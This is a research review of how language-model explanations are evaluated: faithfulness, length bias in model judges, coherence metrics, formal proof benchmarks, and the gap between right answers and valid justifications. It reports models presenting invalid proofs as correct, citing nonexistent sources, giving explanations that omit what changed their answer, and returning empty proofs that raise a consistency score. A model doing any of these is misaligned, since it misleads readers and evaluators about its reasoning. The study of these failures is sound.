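*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations mention what changed a model's answer. The researchers gave a model a question, inserted a random adjective or adverb, and asked again. In one question, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the model must say whether she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B judged that the text left this open. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction" and mentioned the new word in its explanation. In another question, calling a building "greyish" changed the model's answer on whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Its explanation for the new answer was unfaithful because it didn't mention the colour, so readers couldn't learn from it that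 the colour had mattered.

The original version of this test scores the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model could get 100% by repeating the whole question every time. A later version avoids this by using the correlation between how much a word affects the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Siegel and colleagues simplified that to a correlation between two yes-or-no facts. Let *h* be the share of answer-changing words that explanations mention, *f* the share of harmless words that they mention, and *k* the number of answer-changing words per harmless one. The score is

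φ = √*k* (*h* − *f*) / √[(*hk* + *f*)((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*)]

Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 50% of the inserted words that change its answer and 10% of those that don't, while its wordy explanations mention 90% and 50%. Both styles have a gap of 40 percentage points. If half of all insertions change the answer, both score 0.44. But on one of the three datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. At that rate, the concise explanations score 0.15 and the wordy ones 0.09. Out of 1,000 insertions, the wordy explanations mention about 13 of the 14 that change the answer, compared with 7 for the concise ones, but they also mention 493 that don't, compared with 99. Qwen's real explanations also scored higher when the researchers asked it to be concise.

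The concise style is better if a reader minds irrelevant details more than a missing cause. Siegel and colleagues therefore asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations under five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plotted *h* against *f* for each. Their new score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer edge of these points. It runs from 0.5, when mentions are unrelated to what matters, to 1. Each of the two imaginary styles would score 0.7 on its own.

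The study tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every score the study used rose with accuracy on the questions. Instruction tuning let models write more or less on request, but it didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning words that affected the answer and leaving out irrelevant ones, while larger size did. So the larger models weren't more faithful just because they wrote more.

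The test checks only whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so an explanation that called "greyish" irrelevant would still count as mentioning it. Siegel and colleagues also point out that these were common-sense questions, where a capable model may use the same reasons as a person. A model trained to write what people find plausible could then score well without reporting anything about itself.

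### Comparing explanations of different lengths

Length can also bias the choice between two explanations. Longer explanations tend to make readers more confident, and model judges often prefer them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a simple check, which is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether the judge rates it higher. Rewriting can also change the style, so the check doesn't isolate length perfectly.

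One correction is statistical. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which answer a model judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. As *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the method fits the judge's choices with three terms:

log-odds of winning = difference in ability + effect of length difference + effect of the instruction's difficulty

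It then sets the length term to zero. If a model wins 70% of comparisons with an equally able rival only because it writes more, its corrected win rate is 50%. The corrected rankings matched human preferences more closely and were harder to manipulate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

These corrections help catch padding, but an explanation may be longer because it includes a step that the other one left out. Correcting for length alone would then remove the credit for that step too.

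### From six facts to thousands of tokens

Before models could write long explanations, researchers had them assemble explanations from ready-made sentences, a task called explanation regeneration. WorldTree, a collection of school science questions, came with a bank of about 9,000 facts. To explain why rubbing two sticks together is an example of a force producing heat, a system had to find "friction is a kind of force" and a fact about friction raising an object's temperature. The average explanation needed six facts, and some needed 16.

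*Autoregressive Reasoning over Chains of Facts with Transformers* (2020) gives two reasons why the task got harder as the number of facts grew. First, the number of possible combinations grows rapidly. 9,000 facts make about 40 million pairs, but about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> sets of six. Second, a chain can drift away from the question even when each fact relates to the one before it. The scoring made things worse by accepting only one official explanation per question. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task* (2021) reports that the organisers switched to ratings of how relevant each fact was for the 2021 competition.

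Today's models write the facts themselves instead of searching a fixed bank, and they can handle questions far beyond school science. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls even GPQA "clearly saturated", although GPQA grades only the answers. But models still drift. When Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 attempts that had reached a correct answer and then lost it, the main causes were logical drift and misreading the image, not arithmetic.

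Larger models generally need less text for the same problem. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 8,723 tokens and 43.8% accuracy on four maths tests, while one with 4 billion averaged 6,155 tokens and 65.7%. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without letting them write out their reasoning. The best now have a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

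But a more capable model doesn't always write less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than o3 on one set of puzzles and used about 1,000 more tokens per answer. On the same puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were almost equally accurate, but Gemini wrote more than twice as much as o4-mini. Differences that large between similarly accurate models probably come more from how developers trained them than from how much thinking the puzzles required.

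## Coherence: steps that fit together and arguments that hold as a whole

An argument can read smoothly from beginning to end without establishing its conclusion:

> Bakers get up early. People who get up early drink coffee. Anna drinks coffee. So Anna is a baker.

Each sentence picks up something from the one before, so the text has local coherence. Its global coherence is reasonable too, since it keeps to its subject and doesn't contradict itself. But it isn't valid, because nothing in it stops other people from drinking coffee. Nearly the same sentences in another order make a valid argument:

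> Anna is a baker. Bakers get up early. People who get up early drink coffee. So Anna drinks coffee.

A text can also lack global coherence even when each sentence fits the next. Suppose the invalid argument opened with "Anna, who never touches coffee, lives next door to two bakers." The sentence about bakers would read naturally after this opening, but the statement three sentences after the opening that Anna drinks coffee would contradict it.

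How much a coherent text has to spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier give an example from WorldTree, a collection of school science explanations, in which one research team marked the fact that "a part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step and another marked it as unnecessary.

### Which things the sentences mention

Researchers were measuring coherence long before language models could write arguments. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, introduced the entity grid, which tracks the things a text mentions from sentence to sentence. As *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020) describes it, each cell records whether a thing is the subject of the sentence (S), its object (O), in some other role (X) or absent (–). The grid for the invalid argument is:

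| Sentence | Bakers | People | Coffee | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers get up early. | S | – | – | – |
| People who get up early drink coffee. | – | S | O | – |
| Anna drinks coffee. | – | – | O | S |
| So Anna is a baker. | X | – | – | S |

A program counts the transitions down each column, such as S to S or O to –, and learns which mixtures are typical of coherent texts. The usual test, according to *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (2018), is whether the program ranks an original text above a copy with its sentences shuffled.

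This works for spotting disordered text, but it has little to do with logic. In the invalid argument, two of the 12 transitions carry an entity over from one sentence to the next (coffee and Anna), and the valid argument also has two (baker and coffee). The grid doesn't keep the words, so changing the last sentence to "So Anna is not a baker" would leave it unchanged. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) reviews later methods, which use a graph to connect sentences that share an entity, or record the part each entity plays in relations between sentences. More recently, researchers have also used large language models to score coherence.

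### Scores for reasoning steps

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning. The ones they file under "language coherence" measure how predictable the text is to GPT-2 and how grammatical it is, which is closer to fluency. Their Self-Consistency score is a better measure of global coherence. It relies on a small model that reads two sentences and estimates the probability *p* that they contradict each other. For steps *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>N</sub>, the score is

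1 − the highest value of *p*(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*) over all pairs of steps

The invalid argument has four sentences, which make six pairs. If the highest probability of contradiction for any pair is 0.03, the argument scores 0.97. With the opening about Anna never touching coffee, one pair might get 0.98, and the score would drop to 0.02. So the score can catch a contradiction between distant sentences. But it misses the flaw in the original argument, because a conclusion can fail to follow from the earlier steps without contradicting any of them.

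Good reasoning can also get a bad score. A proof that there is no largest whole number may begin by supposing that there is one, so its first and last lines contradict each other on purpose. Long texts are at a disadvantage too, because a text with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps, and one pair wrongly flagged as a contradiction is enough to ruin the score.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, also check whether each conclusion follows. Their example is a model's answer to the question of what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The answer, Earth's gravity, is right, but one step concludes from "moon is a kind of moon" and "earth is a kind of planet" that both are planets. ReCEval estimates three things for each step:

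- the probability that the premises stated in the step imply its conclusion
- 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion
- how much easier the step makes it to predict the final answer

ReCEval calculates the last of these by taking the logarithm of the answer's probability after the step and subtracting the logarithm of its probability before the step. If a step raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is log 2, or one bit. On each measure, the whole text gets the score of its worst step.

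ReCEval is likely to give a low score to "Anna drinks coffee, so Anna is a baker". It is also likely to give a low score to "People who get up early drink coffee, so Anna drinks coffee", even though that inference is fine if an earlier step has established that Anna gets up early. Prasad and colleagues therefore offer a looser version that measures only how much easier the premises make it to predict the conclusion, though a plausible bad inference could pass. ReCEval's last measure uses the answer the text reaches, so a step towards a wrong answer can count as informative too.

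Both papers tested their scores by planting errors in good explanations. They report a correlation that is 0 if a score has no relation to the errors and 1 if it perfectly separates the explanations with errors from those without. Prasad and colleagues found that ROSCOE's contradiction scores reached 0.82 for errors made by inserting a negation, but only 0.16 for errors made by swapping parts. ReCEval reached 0.88 and 0.39 for the same two kinds of error. Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. When people rated the overall quality of model-written solutions to school maths problems, the correlation with ReCEval's best score was 0.36.

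Researchers can also train a model to score steps. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two kinds of training data for these step checkers. One is labels for whether each step is correct, as in PRM800K, a large collection that Nwadike and colleagues recommend. The other is estimates of how likely the model is to reach the right answer from each step. Neither kind of data directly measures coherence, and Lee and Hockenmaier found only one or two published step checkers that do.

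The most flexible option is a model judge with a rubric. The judge in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) sees the problem, the chain of thought and the correct answer, and scores faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality from 1 to 5 each. Such a judge can follow an argument in ordinary language, which the older scores can't. But its verdict is only as reliable as its own reasoning, and model judges sometimes fail to notice even that steps have been shuffled.

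### Proofs that a program can check

A program can check every step of a formal proof, so no judge is needed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses such proofs to test 24 models released since late 2024. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, restore masked parts or fill gaps.

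Most tasks use NDL, a proof language small enough to explain in a prompt. Its statements consist of letters joined by "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Three tasks use equations instead. Two use a Hilbert system, a logic with three axiom patterns and one rule. In this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed nine steps to prove that A implies not-not-A.

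| Model | Easy proofs, strict checker | Easy proofs, lenient checker | Hard proofs | Finding the error in flawed hard proofs | Gaps in equations | Hilbert proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% | 88% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% | 75% | 41% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% | 67% | 40% | 12% |
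| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 21% | 60% | 13% | 42% | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou checked the 400 easy proofs twice, once with a strict checker and once with a lenient one. The strict checker rejected every departure from the rules of NDL. The lenient one repaired brackets and semicolons, ignored double negations and let a model use the rule for the left half of an "and" when it needed the right half, but it still rejected conclusions that didn't follow. Scores were 19 points higher on average with the lenient checker.

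One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures shows why. The model described a correct strategy for a long problem in clear English, but its formal proof went wrong almost immediately because the model read "A and B and C" as "(A and B) and C", which in NDL means "A and (B and C)". Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are better at planning a proof than at executing it. The weakest model, GPT-4o, gained only 5 points because it rarely had a workable plan.

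The conclusion fits the easy problems better than the hard ones. The 300 hard problems used an even simpler language with a single rule for drawing conclusions, which left little to get wrong except the logic. Repairs on these problems added 5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.2, and most of the leading models' remaining failures were logical.

In some of the hard problems, the constraints conflict only when they are all taken together. For example, suppose three towns are each joined to the other two by a road, and each town must have an odd number of open roads. Any two towns can meet this requirement, but all three can't. Each open road is counted once at each end, so the towns' counts must add up to an even number, but the sum of three odd numbers is odd. ProofGrid includes larger puzzles of this type, written as dozens of abstract formulas with no reference to roads or towns.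 In a related type, where the hidden argument is about counting, every model solved less than 40% of the problems.

However, models sometimes do recognise a problem's overall structure. Seventy of the hard problems encode the task of colouring a network so that linked points have different colours. In more than a dozen of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified this task from the formulas. In one, it found four points that were all linked to one another, noted that three colours couldn't be enough, and set out to prove the contradiction case by case.

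### Steps that the model itself rejects

Many failed proofs contain elementary mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 established "A16 or A15" and concluded A15 without ruling out A16. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", although A10 can be true when A4 is false.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou then showed each model its own bad step without the rest of the proof and asked whether the conclusion followed. GPT-5.2 correctly answered that it didn't, and gave the counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. The researchers tested nine leading models this way, using one wrong step from each proof that contained any. The models rejected all 928 steps and on average rated them between trivial and easy. A model that always answered "no" would also have rejected them all, but it couldn't have supplied the right counterexamples.

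The Epistemic Stability Index measures how often this happens. It compares two sets of a model's judgments, in this case its verdicts on single steps and its complete proofs. Let *n* be the number of judgments in the second set, and *m* the number of those that conflict with at least one judgment in the first. The index is

ESI = 1 − log(1 + *γm*/*n*) / log(1 + *γ*)

It is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof has one. The constant *γ*, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou set to 5, makes the index drop steeply for the first few conflicts. GPT-5.2 had 58 proofs out of 300 with a step that it rejected on its own, so its index is

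1 − log(1 + 5 × 58/300) / log 6 ≈ 0.62

| Model | Hard proofs solved | Proofs with a step the model rejects | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 61 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 22% | 79 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 82 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 91 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 114 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 122 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 160 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 161 | 0.27 |

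Of GPT-5.2's 300 proofs, 58 (19%) conflicted with the model's own verdicts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou mistakenly read the model's index of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance of such a conflict, but the index is no longer a probability once logarithms are applied. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had conflicts in more than half of their proofs.

A model can also score well on the index by giving up. OpenAI's o3 ranks above Claude Opus 4.5, although it solved only half as many problems. It sometimes declared a problem too complex and returned an empty proof, which has no steps to reject. A model that returned 300 empty proofs would get a perfect score of 1. The number of conflicts is therefore more useful alongside the share of problems solved than as a ranking on its own.

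Still, the basic finding is solid, though odd. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that a model can't ignore the rest of the proof while it works on a single step, so irrelevant material interferes. They add that a competent person wouldn't make such blunders, though students may make similar ones in exams. Some of the errors may be simple misreadings. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's case, a neighbouring premise was "if not A4 then not A10", which together with A10 does imply A4.

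The errors also cluster. By a conservative count, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,659 wrong steps, all in 91 proofs, or about 18 per proof. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in about 0.9% of its lines, close to the 1% in the popular argument that long explanations are bound to fail. Its 138 errors were all in 58 proofs. If they had been independent, about 60% of its 100-line proofs would have contained at least one.

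### After reinforcement learning

Outcome rewards might teach a model to write steps that fit together but not arguments that are sound as a whole. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) report finding something like this in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on school maths problems, rewarding only the final answer. GPT-4o then translated the solutions into formal logic and checked them for false premises, false rules, arithmetic errors and formatting errors. The researchers called a solution coherent if it had none of these.

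Of the problems that only the trained model got right, about 85% had a coherent solution after training, compared with 0% before. The 0% is true by definition, because the researchers counted coherence only where the answer was right. A fairer comparison uses the problems that both versions got right, where the trained model had a higher share of coherent solutions than the original, up to 96%.

Even this result is shaky, because GPT-4o correctly classified only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled solutions. The set had 100 solutions without errors and 25 with each of four types of error, so a judge that never found an error would have scored 50%.

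The study can't show that coherence improved more than validity, because it didn't measure validity separately. Its list of errors includes bad inferences and missing steps, so a solution with none of the listed errors would be close to valid in the sense used here. In one of the examples for GPT-4o, Alice pays $54,000 for 3,600 acorns, and the solution gives the correct price of $15 each without writing out the division. The instructions count this omission as a false rule. If anything, the study is weak evidence that outcome rewards made the whole solution sounder. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that the study also didn't vary the reward, and sets out to compare rewards for answers, for steps and for both with the same small model.

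DeepSeek built its V3 model and its reasoning model R1 by further training the same pre-trained model. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results, V3 and the May 2025 version of R1 both scored 21% on the easy proofs with the strict checker. With the lenient checker, V3 rose to 33% and R1 to 60%. On the hard proofs, both scored 2% before repairs. After repairs, V3 scored 4% and R1 scored 13%. So the reasoning model seems to have become much better at finding a proof that works as a whole, but no better at writing each line exactly as the rules require. This is the opposite of what Samineni and colleagues suggest. But this is only one pair of models, and their training differed in more than the use of outcome rewards.

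### Larger models and longer training

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how coherence changes with model size. Crowdworkers were trained to mark errors in a paragraph and explain each one, using a method called Scarecrow. They marked more than 41,000 passages in news paragraphs written by people and by models with 117 million to 175 billion parameters.

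Plain incoherence, such as a mother who gives her children cheese toast "but drew a map of it on her toast", became rarer as models grew. Redundancy and self-contradiction became more common in medium-sized or large models, and were rarer in human writing. An example of redundancy is merchants who worry about "poor service or service that is bad". Dou and colleagues explain the increase in contradictions by suggesting that the smallest model made so little sense that it had hardly any chance to contradict itself. They are more cautious about the increase in redundancy, because it depended on how they counted errors.

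Redundancy also depended on how the procedure picked tokens. When it always took the most probable token, GPT-3's text had more errors than that of a model with less than 1% of its parameters. When a penalty for words already used was added, readers marked about as few errors in GPT-3's text as in human writing.

Circling back to an earlier line, a more serious form of repetition, has almost disappeared from the leading models' proofs. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to fill gaps in chains of equations, 64 of 154 answers from Mistral's Magistral did this, as did 42 of 199 from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Only one of GPT-5's 114 answers did, and none from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

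Size alone doesn't explain this progress. On the easy proofs with the lenient checker, the huge Llama 3.1 scored 16%, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 41%. Longer training and more thinking before the answer probably account for much of the rest. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou began their work in late 2024, they worried that even the easiest tasks might be too hard for any model. By early 2026, four models scored at least 97% on the easy proofs, and the best score on the hard ones had reached 72%. All 24 models are now at least one generation old.

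## The gap between a right answer and a valid justification

A model can answer a question correctly and still give no good reason for its answer. The answer-justification gap is the share of problems on which this happens:

gap = P(answer right) − P(answer right and justification valid)

Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 problems correctly, and 74 of those answers come with valid reasoning. The gap is 90 − 74 = 16 percentage points. About 18% of the right answers (16/90) therefore lack valid reasoning.

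These two figures are similar here only because the model is so accurate. A much weaker model with 20 right answers, of which four have valid reasoning, also has a gap of 16 points, but 80% of its right answers lack a valid justification. Someone with a large batch of problems can use the gap in points to estimate what share of them will get a right answer with invalid reasoning. The percentage is more useful to a teacher who has already marked an answer correct and wonders whether to trust the working.

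When outcome rewards raise a model's accuracy but the same share of its right answers still has flawed reasoning, the gap grows in percentage points between how often the model is right and how often it is right with a valid justification.

A valid argument from the facts of a problem can't lead to a wrong answer. So on a given set of problems, the gap is the share of right answers minus the share of valid solutions, and it can't be larger than the share of problems without a valid solution. The gap is zero if a model solves every problem validly or gets every answer wrong. This subtraction works only if both scores come from the same problems and neither gives partial credit. Many published comparisons don't meet both conditions.

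In an early measurement of this gap, *FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) asked models to decide whether a plain sentence agrees with a figurative one and explain why. In one example, the plain sentence describes an assembly hall as cold and dry, and the figurative one compares it to a steam sauna. The paper reported both ordinary accuracy and a stricter accuracy that counted a right answer only if its explanation scored above 50 out of 100. The difference between the two measures the gap between answering and justifying. But the explanation score was based on resemblance to a reference explanation, so an explanation that called steam saunas cold and dry might score well because it shared most of its words with the reference, while a good explanation in different words might fail.

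### From under 5% to full marks

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives high-school students six problems and grades each proof out of seven points. By early 2025, reasoning models could match top students in contests that check only a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave such models the 2025 USAMO problems within hours of their release and asked each one for four full proofs per problem. Four people with olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two marking each problem independently.

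Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. Three models that came out after the contest, o3, o4-mini and an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored between 19% and 30%. (Dekoninck and colleagues later wrote that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, so the two papers seem to disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was out in time.)

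Problem 5 shows how a model can be good at answers and bad at proofs. It asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the sum

C(*n*, 0)<sup>*k*</sup> + C(*n*, 1)<sup>*k*</sup> + … + C(*n*, *n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

is divisible by *n* + 1 for every positive whole number *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *n*. For *n* = 2, the three numbers are 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is 2<sup>*k*</sup> + 2, which is divisible by 3 only if *k* is even. For *n* = 3, the sum is 20 when *k* = 2 and 164 when *k* = 4, and both are divisible by 4. After a few more trials, anyone would guess that the answer is all even numbers, which is correct. But the trials don't prove that every even *k* works for every *n*, and that is the hard part. No model averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 on this problem.

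Flawed logic was the most common fault in the proofs. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases would continue, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently cited sources that don't exist. On problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training with outcome rewards, which teaches models to end with a boxed answer that a program can check.

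Students who fail to solve a problem usually know it, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The exceptions were two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

Later results were much better. In December 2025, official graders marked model-written solutions to the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, with the rubrics used for students. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, a DeepSeek model paired with a system for checking and revising its proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

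For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues had a jury of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mark the proofs first. The jurors used rubrics that a model had drafted and people had heavily revised, and they could run code to check calculations. If their scores were more than two points apart, they read each other's assessments and marked the proof again. The lowest score from the last round of marking counted.

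Taking the lowest score makes sense because model graders tend to be too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while the final human-checked score was 47%. The researchers also reviewed every solution. On the two geometry problems, where some proofs had pages of algebra, they relied on the jurors to find the errors and mainly checked that the marking was consistent.

GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, losing less than one point out of 42 on average. GPT-5.5 came out in April, a month after the contest, so its training data could have included published solutions. That is less likely for GPT-5.4, which came out in the same month as the contest.

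Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 42 out of 42 on the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where 29 points were enough for a gold medal. The model's knowledge ends in May 2026, so memorised solutions can't explain the score. It wrote four proofs for each of the six problems without tools. Three judge models marked each proof against a rubric, and all three accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

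Anthropic ran this test on its own model, and two of the three judges were also Anthropic models. No human checked the other 18 proofs, but the six that experts graded make a perfect exam paper on their own. If the graders were right, there was no gap on these problems, because every solution was valid.

### Answers and proofs on the same problems

Proof contests don't show how often a right answer lacks a valid justification. To measure that directly, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, graded both the answers and the reasoning on the same 200 problems. Their test, IneqMath, consists of new olympiad-level problems about inequalities, written by olympiad medallists. Every problem has a short answer. A much easier problem of the same type asks for the largest *C* such that

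*a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*)

for all positive *a* and *b*. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 ≥ *C*, and 2 also works for any other values one might try. So the answer is probably 2, which is correct, but infinitely many cases remain. The proof is short. The square of √*a* − √*b* can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) ≥ 0.

One model judge checked the final answer, and four others looked for typical flaws: conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, rounded numbers where exact ones were needed, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five checks.

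| Model | Right answer | Right and sound | Gap in points | Share of right answers that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 49.5 | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 34.5 | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 16.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 | 14% |

These gaps are large, mostly because solutions skip steps or draw general conclusions from examples. Averaged over all 29 models, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% generalised from a few cases, but only 7% had an arithmetic mistake. Three of the four judges agreed with people 91% to 96% of the time. The arithmetic judge agreed with people on only 71% of a set of test solutions, but it rejected so few solutions that its mistakes can't explain much of the gap.

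Gemini 2.5 Pro has the smallest gap, but this doesn't show that it justifies its answers well, since it got only 7% of them right. Its score was probably this low because Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens. In another experiment, which used 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions were fully correct.

The table also shows why it matters which figure people quote. The gap grew by 20 points from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to o1, a reasoning model, but a right answer from o1 was slightly more likely than one from GPT-4o to have sound reasoning behind it.

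*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) compared answers and proofs using different problems for each. Its IMO-AnswerBench has 400 altered olympiad problems with short answers. Its IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that require proofs, half basic and half advanced, and human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
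|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

Subtracting a model's proof score from its answer score is not a sound way to measure the gap, because the result depends too much on how hard each set of problems is. For Grok 4, subtracting 18.6 from 73.1 gives 54.5 points. With the basic proofs, the same subtraction gives 26.4 points for Grok 4 and −9 for the top model, which is impossible for a real gap.

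Comparing models is more informative. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were almost equally good at short answers, but Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored twice as high on the advanced proofs. So even in 2025, skill at finding answers didn't determine skill at justifying them. The top model's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Google used these tests while developing it.

Testing a model on problems whose solutions are already public can also make it look better at proofs than it is. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, scored 76.2% on the six advanced problems taken directly from the 2025 USAMO, but only 11.1% on the 18 new ones. The USAMO solutions had been public for months by the time of the test.

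### Research problems

MathArena provides some of the best current evidence about research mathematics, but it leaves the size of the gap unclear. Its final-answer benchmark, ArXivMath, draws its questions from new papers. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of that edition's questions correctly. However, the graders compare only a model's final answer with the paper's, and a model can sometimes guess an answer it can't prove.

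ArXivLean, another part of MathArena, does require proofs. Models have to prove results from new papers in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The September 2026 editions of the two tests allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Final answers | Proofs in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 47.2% |
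| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 17.0% |

A proof that passes the checker is valid, so Claude Opus 5.5 gave a valid justification for nearly half of these new research results. The columns differ by 35 to 56 points, but these differences don't measure the gap between a right answer and a valid justification, because the two tests use different problems and writing a Lean proof is harder than writing an ordinary one. A model may have a good argument and fail to translate it into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol on Lean proofs despite giving fewer right answers, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that its better coding skills helped.

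By contrast, the selection of problems raised the models' scores. A human reviewer kept only results whose proofs people could reasonably write out in Lean. Without this filter, models scored close to zero.

Whether a missing proof misleads readers also depends on whether the model says it is guessing. GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers on the August edition of ArXivMath and presented all of them as guesses. A right answer presented as a guess still counts towards the gap because it has no valid justification, but readers know not to rely on it. None of the gap measurements above separates admitted guesses from false proofs.

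### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Outside mathematics, people often justify an answer by pointing to a source. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and draw boxes around the passages, tables or pictures that supported their answer.

A model judge graded each answer from 0 to 5. The strict score is the share of responses with an answer grade of at least 4 and sufficient evidence. Evidence was sufficient if the boxes matched at least 60% of the essential items, or if the judge rated how well they supported the answer at 4 or higher out of 5.

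| Model | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
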